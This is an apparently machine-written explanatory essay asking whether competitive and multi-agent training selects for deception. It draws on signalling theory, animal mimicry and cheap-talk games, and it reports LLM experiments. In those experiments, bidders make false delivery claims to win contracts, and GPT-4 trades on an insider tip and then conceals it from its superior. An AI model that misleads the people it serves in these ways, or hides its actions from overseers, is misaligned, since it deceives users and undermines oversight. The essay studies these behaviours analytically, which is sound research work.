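# Does competitive and multi-agent training select for deceptive strategies?

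## What counts as a deceptive signal, and what it means for training to select one

Competitive training rewards an artificial agent for doing better than other agents, for instance by winning a game or getting a customer to choose it over a rival. Often the agent has information that the others lack, and it would do better if they acted on false beliefs. Biologists study this situation in animals, and game theorists study it in markets and card games, under the name of signalling theory. Whether competition makes agents more deceptive is mostly an empirical question, but the answer also depends on what counts as deception and what would show that training caused it.

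*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which two language models bid for a client's contract. Each bidder has a private profile of what it can do, at what cost and by when. The client, a third model, picks a winner from the bidders' public statements alone, while a separate auditing model also reads the profiles and counts the false claims. If a bidder's profile puts a job at ten weeks and the client wants it in six, the bidder would probably lose by stating ten weeks, but it can falsely state six instead.

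The bidder is the sender, and the client is the receiver, the agent that sees the message and chooses how to act. The promise of six weeks is a signal, which is an act or trait whose function is to change what a receiver does. Each side's payoff is what it gets from the receiver's choice, here a contract for the bidder and a punctual or late job for the client. Offers can be signals too, as when a bargaining program feigns interest in an item it does not value so that it can later give it up for something better. A cue also gives a receiver information, but it does not have the function of changing what the receiver does. A bird that rustles the leaves while it feeds gives away its position to predators, but the rustling is only a cue because it has no such function. If overstretched bidders happened to write shorter bids, the length would also be a cue.

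### Function and intention

Biologists define deception by what a signal does, because many deceivers lack intentions. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flash of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that answer. *Deception* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2017) summarises the standard biological definition, under which the flash is deceptive because it carries false information, the sender gains and the receiver does worse than it could have. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, keep the misleading signal and the sender's gain as the core of the definition. Their reason for requiring the gain is important for machine learning. If misleading a receiver benefits the sender, something such as selection pressure reinforces the misleading signal, and the receiver's mistake is no longer an accident.

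"Misleading" also needs a definition that doesn't assume minds. The philosopher Brian Skyrms measures the information that a message *m* carries about a state of the world *q* as log₂(P(*q*|*m*)/P(*q*)), which is positive if the message makes the state more probable and negative if it makes it less probable. He counts a message as misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises that of any false one. Fallis and Lewis think this definition counts far too many messages as misleading, and one of Skyrms's own games shows why. Females of an imaginary species come in three equally common types: terrestrial, amphibious and aquatic. The male chooses where to mate. Terrestrial and amphibious females both get 10 on the beach instead of 2. The male gets 8 there with either type, but would get 10 if he knew the type and chose dry land or water accordingly. Suppose these two types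 send the same message and aquatic females send another. When a male meets an amphibious female, her message raises his probability that she is terrestrial, which is false, from 1/3 to 1/2. He goes to the beach, where she gains and he loses a little, so the message counts as deceptive under Skyrms's analysis.

But the receiver's probability for the true state, "amphibious", has also risen from 1/3 to 1/2. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, an essay on the same puzzle, proposes judging a message by the logarithm of the probability the receiver assigns to the true state, and by that measure the shared message is merely vague. This seems the better test. A bidder that writes "within the quarter" when it means ten weeks has withheld information, but the client may still know more than before.

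A deceptive signal is one that benefits the sender by leading the receiver to act as if something false were true, whether or not the sender intends it. Artiga and Paternotte would drop the requirement that the sender benefit and ask only whether the trait's function is to mislead. *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2024) applies the same criterion to people. For a trained agent, this disagreement matters little in practice, because reward gives the agent's behaviour its function.

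Philosophers usually define deception more strictly. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Lying is telling another person something one believes to be false, with the intention that they believe it. A lie doesn't have to succeed, or even be false. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner invents a hiding place for his comrade to mislead his guards, and the comrade turns out to be there, so the prisoner lied but did not deceive the guards about where the man was.

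Carrying intention over to software is awkward, since nobody can simply look up what a program believes. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) keeps it all the same and defines deception by a language model as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, leave it out. For them deception is the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, and the system needs no literal beliefs or goals. Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in a survey also called *AI Deception*, offer a more formal version with three conditions:

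- The receiver's action brings the signaller an actual or potential gain.
- The action is rational given what the receiver believes.
- That belief is out of line with the signaller's own.

Their survey correctly presents this as a definition that doesn't require intention, but the last condition still requires the signaller to believe something. It is easy to attribute a belief to a bidder with a written profile, but not to a chatbot answering a question about medieval trade. To say the chatbot lied, we would need evidence that the model represents its own statement as false.

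### Where the definitions come apart

A moth that looks like bark intends nothing, so it deceives nobody under the philosophers' definition. For biologists, the difficulty is that the moth may not be signalling. Artiga and Paternotte point to John Maynard Smith and David Harper's widely used definition, under which a signal works because the receiver's response to it has also evolved. Camouflage works by provoking no response, so under this definition it is deception without a signal. By contrast, the palatable tiger moths in *A framework for understanding post-detection deception in predator–prey interactions* make clicks like those of their chemically defended relatives. Predators respond to such clicks as a warning, and the edible moths exploit that response.

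A bluff is a move in a game of hidden information that represents a stronger position than the player holds. Bluffing in poker easily fits the functional definition. Fallis and Lewis note that a big bet can work by making the opponent doubtful enough to fold, even if it doesn't convince him that the hand is strong. They add that deception should be possible even when the opponent knows that the bettor sometimes bluffs. A bluff is not a lie on the traditional definition, however, because a bet is not a statement. We can count a poker program's bluffs without deciding whether it intends them.

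Silence is harder to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry holds that on the traditional view nobody can lie by omission, though one can deceive by keeping quiet, and it reports a dispute over whether leaving someone ignorant is deception. The functional definition suggests that a bidder who omits a delivery date is withholding information when the client treats the date as unknown, but is sending a deceptive signal when clients take silence to mean "no problem" and bidders have learned to be silent for that reason.

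True statements can also deceive. In an example from the encyclopedia, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, and she replies that he has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks. Her reply is true, but she went out with Valentino last night. Both definitions can count her reply as deception without making it a lie. Many measurements also miss this kind of deception. The deception rate that Ying and colleagues report is the share of sessions in which a bidder says at least one false thing, so a bidder that misled clients using only true statements could score zero.

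Park and colleagues separate two requirements of an honest commitment: the speaker must mean it when making it, and must then keep it. An agent that meant its promise but broke it after finding a better move has failed only the second. The agent is unreliable and may deserve punishment, but its promise accurately signaled its plan at the time. Training can blur this distinction. If reward strengthens both making promises and breaking them once they have had their effect, each promise may match the agent's plan when it is sent, even though the pattern as a whole has come to lure other agents.

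Factual errors are in principle the easiest case to distinguish from deception, but language models make so many that these errors may cause the most trouble in practice. Chen and colleagues propose three observable marks of a strategic falsehood: it becomes more likely the more useful it is to the sender, it recurs in similar circumstances, and it measurably changes what the receiver believes and does. For example, a bidder that misreports its schedule in both directions is making mistakes, but if it only ever shortens the schedule, the misreporting needs another explanation.

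### Four processes that select a signal

Training selects a deceptive signal if the signal becomes more common because of the reward it earns. Suppose the ten-week bidder writes "six" in 10% of its bids. The client chooses it 60% of the time when it writes "six" and 20% when it writes "ten".

Natural selection copies genes, with mutation and recombination supplying the variation and surviving offspring serving as the reward. If bidders were animals that bred in proportion to the contracts they won, the average success would be 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.24, and the false type's share would be 0.06/0.24, or 25%, in the next generation, then 50%, 75% and 90% in the three after that. The animals don't have to understand the process. A *Photuris* female whose flash is a slightly better imitation eats slightly better, and her daughters inherit the flash. The same process occurs in robots when engineers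 breed their control programs.

Fine-tuning on winning outputs follows the same arithmetic as breeding, though it looks quite different. The developer lets a model write many bids, discards the losers and trains the model to imitate the winners, without asking for false bids or labelling them. If six false bids and eighteen honest ones win out of a hundred, a quarter of the training set is false, and a model that imitated it perfectly would make the false claim in 25% of its next bids. The process copies text, the variation comes from randomness in the model's word choice, and the reward is inclusion in the training set.

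Reinforcement learning adjusts a single policy step by step instead of replacing one generation with the next. The policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. It samples actions from those probabilities and receives a number as reward, and the algorithm then shifts the policy's parameters so that actions with above-average reward become more likely. In the simplest version, the shift is proportional to (*R* − *b*)∇log π(*a*), where *R* is the reward, *b* is the average reward, π(*a*) is the probability of the action taken, and ∇log π(*a*) is the direction of parameter change that raises that probability fastest. If *b* is 0.24, a false bid earns 0.36 more than average and an honest one 0.04 less. A policy that never tried writing "six" would get no reward for it that could make it more likely, which is one reason a model's behaviour at the start of training matters so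 much.

*Catch me if you can*, a study of dodging in wild mice, describes the psychologist Robert Mitchell's four levels of deception. The third level covers deceptive behaviour that an animal learns through reward. At this level, the animal acts intentionally but does not intend to deceive. A policy trained on reward may similarly learn a habit that misleads others without necessarily representing them as misled.

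The fourth process, an agent rewriting its own instructions, is the one Ying and colleagues used. After a bidding session, the model reads the transcript, draws a lesson from it and revises the text that tells it how to bid. The revised text carries over, while the model's weights, the numbers that training normally adjusts, stay the same. The model's ideas about what to change supply the variation, and the outcome of the session is the reward signal. This is selection only in a loose sense, because the revision depends on the model's guess about why it lost rather than on bad variants dying out, as they do in breeding. If the model learned in its original training that bidders win by exaggerating, it may write that down without exaggeration ever having been tested. Several rounds, in which the agent kept only the revisions that won, would come closer to the other three processes. Ying and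 colleagues ran one round to isolate the immediate effect of a single session.

### Self-play and equilibrium

All of this arithmetic assumes that the client's behaviour is fixed. A client that could learn would stop believing the six-week estimate after repeatedly waiting ten weeks, and the 60% would fall. In self-play, opponents adapt in this way by design. The agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, so it soon faces opponents that use the tricks it has learned and any defences they have found. The payoff of a signal therefore changes while training is still strengthening it.

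The process may settle at an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. An equilibrium can include deception. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* describes a game in which males of high or low quality display to females. Every male gets 2 from mating and 1 otherwise. A female gets 2 from a high-quality mate, 0 from a low-quality one and 1 from refusing. Males can send a signal of quality, which reduces a low-quality male's payoff more than a high-quality male's. In one equilibrium, every high-quality male sends it and some low-quality males do too. The payoffs determine how many, because females must be indifferent between accepting and refusing a signaller. This requires a signaller to be equally likely to be of high or low quality, since ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1. If a quarter of males are of high quality, one in three of the others must therefore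 be bluffing. Females accept signallers just often enough that a low-quality male's expected gain from bluffing equals what he loses by sending the signal. Females would do better to refuse signallers if more males bluffed, and would accept them all if fewer did, which would make bluffing worthwhile again.

Self-play doesn't always reach such a point. It can cycle through the same strategies, as two rock-paper-scissors players do if each always picks the throw that beats the other's last one.

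Evolutionary stability is a stricter condition. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once it is common in a population, a rare alternative cannot displace it. If E(*s*,*t*) is the payoff of playing *s* against *t*, then *s* is stable when, for every alternative *t*, either E(*s*,*s*) > E(*t*,*s*), or the two are equal and E(*s*,*t*) > E(*t*,*t*). An invasion experiment would test this by filling the market with deceptive bidders, adding a few honest ones, and checking whether the honest ones spread. Ying and colleagues call deception in their market evolutionarily stable, but their single round of rewriting shows only a change in one direction and cannot test stability.

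### Selection and elicitation

A misleading output is, by itself, weak evidence of what produced it. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, describes a system that flips one coin to decide whether to announce that it will trade on inside information, and another to decide whether to announce that it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time the result looks like a plan to cheat and conceal it, though nothing in the mechanism favours concealment. Shkolnikov also separates several claims that experimenters tend to conflate, including that a model prefers the false answer, that it does so because misleading the recipient is advantageous, and that the strategy originated in the model rather than in its prompt or training data.

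To judge the effect of competition, we need to distinguish selection from elicitation. Selection is a change in behaviour caused by training, while elicitation is behaviour that an already trained model shows when placed in a suitable situation. Establishing selection requires measuring behaviour in the same situations before and after training. It also requires a control in which the same model gets the same amount of training on the same tasks, but without the reward for beating a rival. Without that control, practice alone could explain the result. For example, bidders that have learned to write fuller bids make more claims of every sort, including false ones.

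The bidding experiment passes half of this test. When the instructions did not mention deception, all six models won more often and made deceptive claims in more of their turns. The share of turns with a deceptive claim rose by 0.12 to 0.20. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.64 to 0.78, while the win rate rose from 0.06 to 0.48. But the proportion of sessions with at least one falsehood was already 0.84 to 0.94 before any rewriting, and rose by only 0.04 to 0.08. By this measure, most of the deception was there at the start, and the market mainly elicited it.

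The experiment also had no arm without competition. If GPT-5 had gone from 0.64 to 0.76 after rewriting its instructions with no rival to beat, competition would account for only 0.02 of the 0.14 rise. Ying and colleagues varied the guidance for the rewriting, and one version told the models to favour honesty, but every version kept the contest. Under the honesty guidance, Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract with deceptive claims in only about 40% of its turns, yet it made more such claims per session than the bidders without guidance (more than 5, against about 3.7). The honesty-guided bidders were still often deceptive, so their success does not show that honesty wins, but it does not support the claim that winning required more deception either.

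In the unguided runs, Gemini's written reflections contained an explicit choice to deceive in 80% of turns, so simple error is unlikely to explain much of what it wrote. But this doesn't show whether the intention to mislead came from the contest or from the many stories of salesmanship in the model's training data. Chen and colleagues also warn that nobody yet knows how far such reasoning traces reveal a real intention.

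If an experiment includes no training, its deception rate can show only elicitation. Shkolnikov discusses a well-known example by Scheurer and colleagues, in which GPT-4 played an investment manager, traded on an insider tip and then hid that from its superior. The prompt supplied the role and the pressure to perform, and changing the instructions altered how often the model made the trade. Some earlier stage of training may well have taught GPT-4 to conceal things when telling the truth would have bad consequences, but only a comparison with a model trained without that stage could show this.

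## Conflict of interest, and why receivers go on listening

A sender gains by misleading a receiver only when it wants the receiver to do something the receiver would not do if it knew the facts. When both want the same thing, honesty needs no enforcement. The philosopher David Lewis showed this in 1969 with a game he illustrated using the lanterns of the American Revolution. A sexton sees whether the British are coming by land or by sea and can hang one lantern or two. Paul Revere, who can't see the British, chooses which warning to give based on the lanterns. Both men get 1 if he gives the right warning and 0 otherwise.

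Suppose the sexton hangs one lantern for land and two for sea, and Revere acts accordingly. If the sexton alone swapped the lanterns, Revere would give the wrong warning and both would get 0, so the sexton has no reason to do it. The arrangement is stable even though the choice of lanterns doesn't directly affect either player's payoff and nobody punishes a liar. The opposite code would work equally well, because the lanterns get their meaning only from how the players use them. Lewis called both codes signalling systems. The game also has useless equilibria. If the sexton always hangs one lantern, Revere may as well ignore it, and if Revere ignores the lanterns, the sexton gains nothing by changing what he hangs.

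Skyrms found that agents can often arrive at a signalling system through crude trial and error, without planning one. The sender has an urn for each state and the receiver has an urn for each signal, and each urn starts with one ball for every option. Each player draws a ball, does what it indicates and puts it back, adding another ball of the same kind after a success. With two equally likely states, two signals and two acts, this process leads to a signalling system with probability 1. With three or more states, it sometimes gets stuck in a code that uses one signal for two states.

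*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studied a harder version, in which the state is one of 21 points between 0 and 1 and both players lose the square of the receiver's error. The sender is a reinforcement learner, and the receiver always knows the sender's current strategy and makes the best response to it. All 1,000 runs that began with meaningless messages ended with at least 98% of the gain that perfect communication would bring. If the sender happens to use one message slightly more often in one state, the receiver's response to that message moves towards that state. This benefits the sender, which then uses the message in that state even more often.

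The missing 2% comes from exploration. A learning sender sometimes picks messages at random, so the receiver treats extreme messages with caution. The sender then does better by exaggerating, and some of the states near 0 and 1 end up sharing a message. Exaggeration therefore doesn't prove a conflict of interest, because here it began as a correction that helped both sides.

### How much honesty survives a conflict

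A sender and a receiver have a conflict of interest if they would prefer different actions by the receiver in the same circumstances. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much information a sender can convey despite such a conflict when it has only cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send, bind nobody and cannot be checked. In their standard example, only the sender sees a state ω, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver chooses an action *a* and loses (*a* − ω)². The sender loses (*a* − ω − *b*)², so its preferred action is always higher than the receiver's by *b*, which is called its bias.

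Suppose a department needs a share ω of a budget. The finance office wants to grant exactly that share, but the department would like 0.1 more. If the office believed every figure, a department that needed 0.5 would ask for 0.6. If the office expected this and subtracted 0.1, the department would ask for 0.7, so exact figures can't keep their meaning while both sides adapt.

Vaguer messages can. Suppose the department says only "low" or "high" and switches from one to the other at a cutoff *t*. The office grants the average need behind each message, which is *t*/2 for "low" and (1 + *t*)/2 for "high". The code is stable if a department that needs exactly *t* is indifferent between the two grants. The amount it wants, *t* + *b*, must then lie halfway between them:

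*t* + *b* = ½[*t*/2 + (1 + *t*)/2], which gives *t* = ½ − 2*b*.

With *b* = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3 and the grants are 0.15 and 0.65. A department that needs 0.25 would like 0.35. Saying "high" would get it 0.30 too much, and saying "low" gets it only 0.20 too little, so it truthfully says "low". The gap between the grants deters it from exaggerating, much as a penalty would.

With more messages, the same condition applies at each cutoff and makes each interval 4*b* longer than the one below it. The lowest interval has a positive length only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is below 1, where *N* is the number of messages. For *b* = 0.1 this quantity is 0.4 with two messages and 1.2 with three, so at most two messages are possible. The last column of the table gives the share of the receiver's expected squared error that the best available code removes.

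| Bias *b* | Most messages possible | Cutoffs | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 96% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0% |

In the last row, the only equilibrium left is babbling, in which messages are unrelated to the state and the receiver ignores them. Babbling is also possible at every smaller bias, as it was for Revere. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which translates game theory into the terms of reinforcement learning, describes the counterpart of babbling as a channel that the agents ignore. When trained agents ignore a channel, the cause may therefore be a conflict of interest rather than a failure of the learning algorithm.

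The sender is also worse off because of the conflict. At *b* = 0.1 the department's expected loss is 0.041, compared with 0.010 if it always told the truth and the office believed it. The department would be better off unable to lie, which is one reason senders sometimes accept burdens or checks on what they say.

So the model predicts that conflict of interest makes messages less informative, but not that lying is stable. The office knows what "high" means, so its grants are right on average. But this result assumes that the receiver knows the sender's bias and has fully adapted to the sender's code. Deception is easier when either assumption fails.

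### What learning agents do

Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, tested whether agents that know none of this theory would learn to behave as it predicts. Both players were simple reinforcement learners, each with a table of how much reward each option had produced so far. The state took one of six values, 0.2 apart, and a pair could play up to ten million rounds while gradually ceasing to experiment. Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations for each of 101 biases between 0 and 0.5.

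At nearly every bias, the pairs settled into an equilibrium or came very close to one. The messages became steadily less informative as the bias rose. Between biases of 0.1 and 0.3, they were as informative as in the best equilibrium or the next one down, and both agents did better than they would have without talking. Above 0.3, babbling is the only equilibrium of this six-state version. The learners fell furthest short of the most informative equilibrium at small biases. Because the states are 0.2 apart, a sender with a bias below 0.1 would overshoot and do worse by claiming the next state up, so complete honesty is an equilibrium. The learners reached it only when the bias was nearly zero.

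These runs have the control that the bidding experiment lacked, since the agents got the same training with and without a conflict of interest. The conflict selected for vagueness, as Crawford and Sobel's model predicts.

Noukhovitch and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, had already found a similar pattern with neural networks. In their game the sender and the receiver each have a target on a circle, and the angle between the targets sets the degree of conflict, from 0°, where both want the same action, to 180°, where whatever one gains the other loses. Without communication, each agent misses its target by 90° on average. Noukhovitch and colleagues found that agents communicated in proportion to how far their interests overlapped, and that agents using standard learning algorithms could learn to communicate even when partly in competition.

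The 90° baseline also helps show who gains. If a receiver learned the state exactly and went to its own target, the sender would miss by the angle between the targets. At 60° both would still beat the baseline, but at 120° the sender would have done better to send no message. Noukhovitch and colleagues insist on separating communication from manipulation for this reason, since a message that changes what the receiver does may have helped only one of the two. They also returned to a negotiation game in which earlier researchers had failed to get self-interested agents to use a free message channel. The agents communicated only when both could benefit, which required only a small change to the game.

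Both experiments suggest that conflict of interest makes agents communicate less, but neither receiver had to deal with a code that kept changing. When Calvano and colleagues gave their learning sender a bias of 0.1 or 0.2, its code never settled. They proved that, with even a modest bias, none of the Crawford and Sobel equilibria is a stable end point for their learner. In the simulations, the sender used one message, or a few, for all the highest states. For each lower state, it switched to the message of a higher state, the receiver learned to discount that message, and the sender moved up again. The lowest message eventually fell out of use, so the receiver treated it as uninformative, and the sender began using it for the middle states.

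The two sets of results probably differ because Condorelli and Furlan let experimentation die away, while the sender in *The Algorithmic Advantage* always keeps experimenting a little, which continually changes what its messages mean. The inflation didn't hurt the receiver, who knew the current code at every step. Both sides did better than in the best Crawford and Sobel equilibrium, because the shifting messages revealed more about the state than a stable code could.

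A slower receiver might fare much worse. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that a sender facing an outdated receiver would overcorrect, and that the cycles might grow or collapse into babbling. Each round of inflation would mislead the receiver until it caught up. Naive receivers, which take messages at face value, never catch up. Calvano and colleagues found the same patterns of learning when they added some naive receivers. An inflated message deceives these receivers even though the sophisticated ones read it correctly.

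Language models clearly raise this problem, since people and other models already take their words to mean something. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as the sender in Crawford and Sobel's game. The prompt stated the bias and the payoffs, and the models had no training in the game. They mostly announced the true state plus their bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. On a scale where 0 is babbling and 1 is full revelation, the messages scored about 0.82 at a bias of 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the best equilibrium. It made almost no difference whether the prompt stressed honesty or told the models to maximise their payoff.

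Suppose the state is 0.5, the bias is 0.12 and the model reports 0.62. A receiver that believes the report does exactly what the sender wants, but one that has seen enough of the sender's reports subtracts 0.12 and learns the truth. Hasani Balyani and colleagues scored the messages with the second kind of receiver, a statistical decoder fitted to each model's own output, so the models gained nothing by exaggerating. The experiment measures elicited behavior and does not show what the models would learn if trusting receivers rewarded them for inflated reports.

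### Living off honest signals

*Photinus* males still answer the false flashes of *Photuris* females, even though natural selection has had plenty of time to eliminate this response. This is partly because responding to a signal can be a receiver's best strategy even when the signal is often false.

Suppose a feeding bird loses 5 units in missed food when it flees from an alarm call, and 100 units when it ignores a real predator. If a share *p* of the alarms are true, the bird loses 100*p* on average by ignoring one, so it should flee whenever *p* is above 5%. It should still flee if eighteen alarms out of nineteen are false. *Who do you trust?* (Cunha and Griesser, 2021) gives this as the general reason why deceptive warnings work in so many species: ignoring them is very risky.

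The same numbers show why deceivers do better when they are rare. Suppose the bird hears ten true alarms a week. It would lose 1,000 by ignoring them all and loses 50 by fleeing from them, so responding saves it 950. Each thief that moves into the area adds twenty false alarms a week, and the bird loses another 100 by fleeing from those. With nine thieves, the bird hears 190 alarms and loses 950 by fleeing from all of them, which is still slightly better than ignoring them. With a tenth thief, it hears 210 alarms and would lose 1,050 by fleeing, so it should stop responding, and then all ten thieves go hungry. Biologists call this negative frequency dependence, meaning that a trait benefits its carriers less as it becomes more common. Real birds don't switch at a sharp threshold, but the value of the true alarms still limits how much the thieves can take from them.

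The fork-tailed drongo, a bird of southern Africa, gets some of its food this way. It follows other animals, such as pied babblers and meerkats, and gives true alarms when it sees a predator. When one of these animals finds a large piece of food, the drongo may give a false alarm and take what the animal drops. *Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird* (Flower, Gribble and Ridley, 2014) reports 688 attempted thefts by 64 wild drongos during 847.5 hours of observation in the Kalahari, or about one every 74 minutes. Stolen food makes up 23% of what drongos eat by weight.

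When a drongo is on watch, babblers spend less time looking out for predators and find more food. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* describes the false alarms as something babblers must tolerate in exchange for better defence. Because the drongo's honest calls are often useful, babblers keep listening, and the drongo continues to benefit from its false ones.

Babblers grow sceptical only of the particular types of alarm call they hear repeatedly. Flower and colleagues played alarm calls to 22 babblers that were handling food. Each session had three calls, played twenty minutes apart. When all three were of the same type, the birds spent less time responding to the third. When the third was of a different type, they responded as strongly as before. Drongos can exploit this because each has between 9 and 32 types of alarm call. Of the 51 types that researchers have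 recorded in false alarms, 45 imitate other species. In 151 repeated attempts on the same target, drongos changed their call 74% of the time. They were more likely to change it after a failure, and doing so made success more likely.

The drongo resembles the inflating sender in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, which also switched to a new message when the receiver had discounted the old one. But the babblers adjust too slowly, so the drongo gets its meal. Flower and colleagues leave open whether drongos understand what their victims believe, and learning from which calls have worked might be enough. The researchers also suspect that the trick has a limit, since the victims may eventually learn to discount all of a drongo's calls.

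Mimics of other species face the same constraint. On coral reefs, the bluestreak cleaner wrasse removes parasites from larger fish, which hold still for it. The false cleanerfish looks like the wrasse and sometimes bites a piece out of the fins of a fish that holds still. According to *Who Resembles Whom?*, a study of look-alikes among reef fishes, the mimic may bite the same victim several times in quick succession before the victim avoids it, and experienced fish learn to tell the two species apart. They then avoid the mimic or attack it. However, *The false cleanerfish relies on aggressive mimicry to bite fish fins* reports that off Okinawa the mimic feeds mainly on the tentacles of tubeworms. A deceiver with another source of food can stay rare enough for its deception to keep working.

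There is some direct evidence that competition raises the rate of deception. *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?* found more apparently false alarms when competition for food was high. This evidence is weaker than the drongo evidence because nobody has played the calls back to the monkeys, and the call may instead be a general alert or a sign of distress that is also common when monkeys compete for food.

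A training environment can reproduce the conditions that let the drongo's deception succeed. If most bidders in a market state their schedules honestly, clients do well to believe them, and a false schedule earns a high reward. Training will then reinforce false schedules until they are so common that clients, which are also learning, stop trusting what bidders say. In self-play, a deceptive strategy benefits less from other senders' honesty, because once the policy learns it, every sender soon uses it. This should discourage a policy from always exaggerating, but it is less effective against one that, roughly like a drongo, is honest most of the time and misleads only when the reward is large.

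Receivers can also judge a signal by who sent it. Siberian jays warn members of their group about perched predators, and intruding neighbours fake the same warnings to get at food. Cunha and Griesser played recorded warnings to breeding jays in the wild. The breeders fled sooner and stayed away longer when the caller was a former member of their own group than when it was a neighbour or a stranger. This defence depends on recognising the caller, so a drongo that could disguise its identity as well as its call would get past it.

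## What keeps signals honest: cost, trade-offs and proof

A Siberian jay that recognises the caller can discount a false alarm, but many receivers know nothing about the sender. A peahen may choose among unfamiliar males, and a client may read bids from firms it has never hired. Such receivers can still trust a signal if something about it discourages senders that lack the advertised quality from using it.

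### The handicap principle

In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that cost deters dishonest signallers. Darwin had thought that males evolve conspicuous ornaments despite the danger to their survival, because the ornaments bring them more offspring. Zahavi argued that the danger itself makes the ornament worth having. If a large train makes it harder for a peacock to survive, a male that survives with one has shown that he is strong. Zahavi called such traits handicaps and extended the idea to every kind of signal. In a 1997 book, he and Avishag Zahavi wrote that "in order to be reliable, signals have to be costly".

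Penn and Számadó (2019) point out in *The Handicap Principle* that this proposal doesn't explain how cost enforces honesty. If a weak male could grow the same train at the same cost and attract as many females, he would gain from it too.

Alan Grafen's 1990 model supplied a mechanism for the handicap principle and led to its wide acceptance. *A general signalling theory* (Számadó, Zachar and Penn, 2025) sets out Grafen's main example. Females can see a male's level of display, *a*, but not his quality, *q*, which lies between 0 and 1. His fitness is *p*ʳ × *q*ᵃ. The first factor is his reproductive success, where *p* is how highly females rate him based on his display and *r* sets how much their rating matters. The second factor is his chance of survival.

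Suppose one more unit of display raises a male's reproductive success by half. A male of quality 0.9 keeps 90% of his chance of survival, so his fitness changes by a factor of 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35. A male of quality 0.5 keeps only half, and 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so he does better without the extra display. At Grafen's equilibrium, each male displays up to the point where a little more would lower his survival by the same proportion as it raised his reproductive success. Better males reach that point at a higher level of display, so females can infer a male's quality from his display. Grafen concluded that if a trait signals quality, "it must be a handicap".

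John Maynard Smith simplified the problem further in 1991 with the Sir Philip Sidney game, named after the English poet who, according to legend, was dying when he gave his water to another man. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015) describes a version with a parent and its chick. Only the chick knows whether it is hungry. It can beg, at a cost *c*, or keep quiet, and the parent then gives it some food or keeps the food. Because the two are related, each also values the other's fitness, here half as much as its own.

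Suppose the food is worth 0.8 to a hungry chick and 0.3 to a well-fed one, and the parent loses 0.3 by giving it away. The parent values a chick's gain at half, so feeding a hungry chick is worth 0.4 to the parent and feeding a well-fed one is worth only 0.15. The parent therefore wants to feed only a hungry chick. But a well-fed chick still wants the food, because it gains 0.3 and counts only half of its parent's loss, which leaves it 0.15 ahead. A hungry chick comes out 0.65 ahead. If a chick lost nothing by begging, both would beg. If it loses between 0.15 and 0.65, only a hungry chick will beg, so the parent can trust the begging.

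Honest chicks in this game bear a cost when they beg, as Zahavi's principle requires, and that cost can exceed what the information is worth to the parent. If three chicks in ten are hungry and the cost of begging is above 0.2, the parent would do better if no chick begged and it fed none of them, because it also bears half the cost of begging.

### What a cheat would pay

Signals stay honest for different reasons in the two models. In Grafen's, the same display costs weak males more, while in Maynard Smith's, the signal costs well-fed and hungry chicks the same, but well-fed chicks have less to gain. For the first case, suppose that being believed is worth *V* to any sender, and that sending the signal rather than staying quiet costs a high-quality sender an extra *C*ₕ and a low-quality sender an extra *C*ₗ. The signal is honest when *C*ₕ < *V* < *C*ₗ. If the benefit also differs between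 types, each sender compares its cost with its own *V*. With cheap talk, both costs are zero, so nothing in the signal itself separates the types.

A hypothetical client gives a contract worth 10 to any bidder that delivers a working sample within a week. The table shows which bidders would deliver one.

| Cost to a competent bidder | Cost to an incompetent bidder | Who delivers a sample |
|---|---|---|
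| 4 | 15 | only the competent bidder |
| 0 | 15 | only the competent bidder |
| −2 | 15 | only the competent bidder |
| 4 | 8 | both |
| 12 | 15 | neither |

In the second row, the competent bidder already has a spare sample. In the third, it can sell the sample afterwards for more than it cost to make. The sample identifies the competent bidder as well in these rows as in the first, although providing it costs that bidder nothing in the second row and earns it a profit in the third. In the fourth row, the incompetent bidder pays twice as much as its rival and still finds cheating worthwhile, so a difference in cost is not enough to prevent cheating.

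The same arithmetic limits what the designer of a training environment can achieve by charging agents to send messages. A fee of 5 on every sample would raise the costs in the fourth row to 9 and 13, making the sample an honest signal. But if both bidders already paid 4, no such fee could separate them, because both would always make the same choice. Punishing exposed liars is more selective because it raises only the cheat's costs.

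Economists used the idea of differing costs before Grafen did. In 1973 Michael Spence explained how a university degree can show an employer that an applicant is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as studying is harder for less able people. According to *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022), Spence never claimed that able people must bear a handicap for this to work.

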